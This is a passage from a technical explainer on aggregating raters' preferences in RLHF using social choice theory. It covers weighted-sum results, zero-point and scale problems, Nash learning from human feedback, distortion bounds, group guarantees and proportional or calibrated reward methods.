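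Shirali and colleagues turn this into a general result, their Proposition 3.1. Write r for the list of rewards that the rater types assign to an answer, and let f combine the list into one number. A policy trained with a KL penalty depends on differences in f between answers. These differences must therefore stay the same when we add any list of constants, one per type, to every answer's rewards. Moving from r to r + d must then change f by an amount ψ(d) that doesn't depend on r. Moving by d and then by e gives

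ψ(d + e) = ψ(d) + ψ(e),

and the only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. So f is a weighted sum plus a constant. Equal weights give average utility, and Shirali and colleagues think that any others would need a strong justification.

As they state it, the proposition requires only that f rank the answers in the same order, which is slightly too weak to guarantee that f is a weighted sum. The cube of the sum of rewards, for example, meets this condition but is not a weighted sum. The practical conclusion still holds, because the cube ranks answers exactly as the sum does.

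An advocate of max-min must supply the missing constants. They could assume, for example, that everyone's rewards have the same lower bound, as Park and colleagues do when they relate their family of compromises to a method of pooling raters' stated probabilities. Without such an assumption, these compromises have the same problem as max-min. Adding a constant c to one rater's rewards multiplies that rater's term by exp(αc), so the choice of zero points affects how much weight each rater gets. With α = −1, adding 4 to Wei's rewards cuts Wei's weight to about a fifty-fifth of what it was.

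Another way is to measure each rater's utility relative to a baseline answer or policy. Proposition 3.1 doesn't apply here, because it covers only rules that score an answer without using the rewards of other answers. The choice of baseline still greatly affects which policy is chosen. If zero is each rater's utility from their worse answer, the max-min policy gives the short answer 80% of the time. If zero is each rater's utility from a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the max-min policy is the reference policy itself, because any change makes either Wei or the other two raters worse off.

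### Caring more or choosing more consistently

Average utility requires a common scale across raters, though not a zero point. Wei's large coefficient on caution may mean that Wei cares more about caution than the others do, or only that Wei makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the noise in Wei's choices is q times as large as the noise in Ines's and Tom's. Wei's weight on caution is then 4q in units of Ines's and Tom's noise. The three utilities sum to 4 for the short answer and 1 + 4q for the cautious one, so the cautious answer has the higher average only if q exceeds three quarters. If Wei's choices are half as noisy as the others', q is one half and the short answer has the higher average.

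Proposition 3.1 avoids this difficulty by assuming the same logistic noise for everyone. If each rater's noise could have any size, even the ranking by a weighted sum would be ambiguous, unless one rater had all the weight.

A developer could rescale each rater's rewards to run from zero to one. With only two answers, this turns average utility into a majority vote. Nash bargaining, which Park and colleagues discuss as an alternative, multiplies the raters' gains over their worst answers. Using gains removes the need for a common zero. The rule doesn't need a common scale either, because doubling one rater's rewards doubles every product and leaves the best choice unchanged. In the example the product is 2p · p · 4(1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3, the share of raters who lean towards the short answer. The drawback is that Wei's gain of 4 counts for no more than Tom's gain of 1.

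Response times and direct ratings give some information about how strongly people feel, but people also differ in how hastily they choose and how they use a rating scale. For now, putting different raters' preferences on a common scale requires an assumption that the developer has to defend on ethical as well as statistical grounds.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats training as a game between two policies and does not use utilities. Both policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer a random rater prefers wins. The developer looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem, because policies can randomise.

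With the Condorcet cycle of X, Y and Z, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. Any single answer a rival offers wins half its comparisons against the policy. If one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that answer. For a language model, the developer approaches the solution by self-play, training the policy against answers from its earlier versions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the solution is unique when both players have a KL penalty.

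The method needs only pairwise win rates, which can be estimated from anonymous data. It still works when those win rates form a cycle, because it does not need a single reward that fits them all. But with two answers and no KL penalty, it is a majority vote. In the earlier two-type example, it picks the answer that wins 51.4% of comparisons, even though that answer's average utility is −0.8.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

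Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a limit on such losses. They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(s · (u(A) − u(B))). The preference strength s, which they write as β, is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the ratio

highest average utility of any allowed policy / average utility of the method's policy,

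in the worst case over populations, with unlimited comparisons. An allowed policy is one within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

When each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

if there are many possible answers. The limit is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5. Noisier choices allow a better guarantee because they depend more evenly on how much a rater cares. A rater who never makes a mistake reveals only an order.

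The proof places one valuable answer among others that are worth little. Let s be 5, and suppose 2.5% of raters value the special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining raters value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference for the special answer almost exactly balances the majority's slight preference against it, and a small adjustment of the shares makes every win rate 50%. Anonymous comparisons therefore can't reveal which answer is special, even though its average utility is about 0.025 and that of the others is about 0.010.

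Two labels per rater could reveal the minority, since its members keep choosing the same answer. Gölz and colleagues show that, even when labels are linked by rater, the limit still applies to any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to all the others. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods, but a mixed logit fitted to linked data and used to maximise average utility need not be.

Nash learning attains the limit exactly, for any reference policy and any KL limit. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s, the average slope of a rater's choice probability between no difference and the largest possible one, divided by s. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

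σ(s · (u − v)) − ½ ≤ s · (u/4 − ℓv).

Let u be a rater's utility from the Nash policy's answer and v the same rater's utility from the best allowed policy's answer. No allowed policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time, so the left side, averaged over raters and answers, is at least zero. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times that of the best allowed policy, which gives the limit of 1/(4ℓ) above.

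The two-type example comes close to this limit. Dividing its utilities by 5 gives the majority 0.2 for the answer and 0 for the alternative, and the minority 0 for the answer and 1 for the alternative. With s = 5, the choices are the same as before. The average utility is 0.14 for the answer and 0.30 for the alternative, so Nash learning falls short of the best average by a factor of 2.1. But this ratio also depends on the zero point. Adding 0.8 to both of the majority's utilities leaves every choice unchanged and reduces the factor to 1.2.

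### When RLHF does much worse

With no KL limit, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of the optimal distortion, so at most 6.4 when s = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s.

Their construction has three answers, A, B and C. With s = 5, suppose 97% of raters value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Raters prefer A to B 71% of the time, but A beats C in 3.2% of comparisons and B beats C in 3.6%. If C appears in the data 150 times as often as either A or B, the comparisons with C dominate the fit and B gets a higher reward than A. If the reference policy also hardly ever produces C, and the KL limit allows the policy to move freely between A and B but not to C, RLHF chooses B. The average utility is then 0.03, when A would give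 0.19.

This failure requires comparison data that look very different from the reference policy's answers. A developer who collects comparisons on samples from the reference policy avoids the mismatch, but one who reuses a public dataset may not. The failure also requires strong optimisation, because the reward gap between A and B in this example is only about 0.03. A policy trained with λ = 1/2 would choose B over A about 51% of the time. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* lists a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

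A worst case does not predict what will happen with ordinary data. In the Pew surveys that Shirali and colleagues analysed, the Borda count and average reward ranked the options differently on some questions, but that does not show how much average utility is lost. The guarantee for Nash learning is not especially reassuring either. If raters pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues call this limit quite reasonable, but it allows a policy to lose more than half the average utility it could have achieved.

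### Guarantees for every group

A policy with a good average can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to any list of groups fixed in advance, including overlapping ones such as nurses and people over 60. Its method trains one policy that takes the user's group memberships as an input. Within each group, almost no fixed policy beats it on average, so by the same straight-line argument, every group gets the optimal distortion limit at once.

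One comparison per rater is again enough. A group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data, and the number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor. If each pair combines an answer from the current policy with a random one, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of answers instead of its square.

The limit on distortion cannot improve if group membership does not help predict taste. But if nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL constraint allows the model to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

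This partly returns to personalisation, because different users get different answers. It helps only groups that the developer has listed and can recognise when the model is in use. Like Gölz and colleagues, Brodkey and colleagues assume that all raters have the same preference strength, so their theorem doesn't resolve the problem of scale.

### Sharing answers out

If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, then without a KL penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the first. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want each answer's probability to match the share of raters who rank it first. Pairwise win rates aren't enough to determine these shares. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, while in a second population all six orders are equally common. Every win rate is 50%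 in both populations, but a third of raters in the second rank Y first and nobody in the first does.

Raters who put an answer first prefer it in every comparison, so its share of first places cannot exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to this upper limit. In both populations above, X, Y and Z each get a probability of one third, which in the first population is two thirds of X's share of first places.

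With M answers, no method based on win rates can always guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proportional share. For 100 answers that is 2%, so the guarantee is weak for open-ended text unless raters' favourites fall into a few clear kinds. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing an answer that beats every other answer. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its share and won 60% of comparisons with a random choice. RLHF won 78% but gave some people's favourites zero probability.

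*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward functions instead. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the share of reward functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. About 1/ε functions are enough for an average error of order ε. The developer can train a policy on each function, then offer users several answers or pick a policy at random. The functions need not correspond to real groups, because different populations can produce the same win rates. The paper also proves that a nearly calibrated set can leave out extreme outliers, which keeps the set small but may exclude the people whom max-min would protect.

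Giving each answer as often as raters prefer it suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 5% of raters prefer a false answer about drug interactions, few developers would want the model to give that answer 5% of the time.

### What each objective needs from the data

| Objective | What the developer has to learn |
|---|---|
| Average utility | Each answer's mean utility, on a common scale |
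| Max-min | Every rater type's utilities, with a common scale and zero point, but not the types' shares |
| Averages that penalise inequality | The mixing distribution, with a common scale and zero point |
| Nash bargaining | Every type's utilities and share, with no common scale or zero point |
| Nash learning | Pairwise win rates |
| Nash learning for groups | Win rates within each group, and each user's memberships |
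| Proportional policy | Win rates for a partial guarantee, or the shares of first choices for exact proportions |
| Calibrated set of rewards | Pairwise win rates |

Measuring inequality takes two ordinary comparisons per rater; one is not enough, as the discussion of identification showed. For linear utilities, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one comparison is enough if the rater also grades how strong the preference is.

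The zero point of each rater's utility is an assumption of the model. Writing utility as φ · β gives every rater the same utility for an answer whose features are all zero, and no comparison can test that. A developer who wants to penalise inequality should therefore measure each rater's utility relative to a meaningful baseline, such as a refusal or the reference policy's usual answer, and check whether the chosen policy changes under another reasonable baseline.
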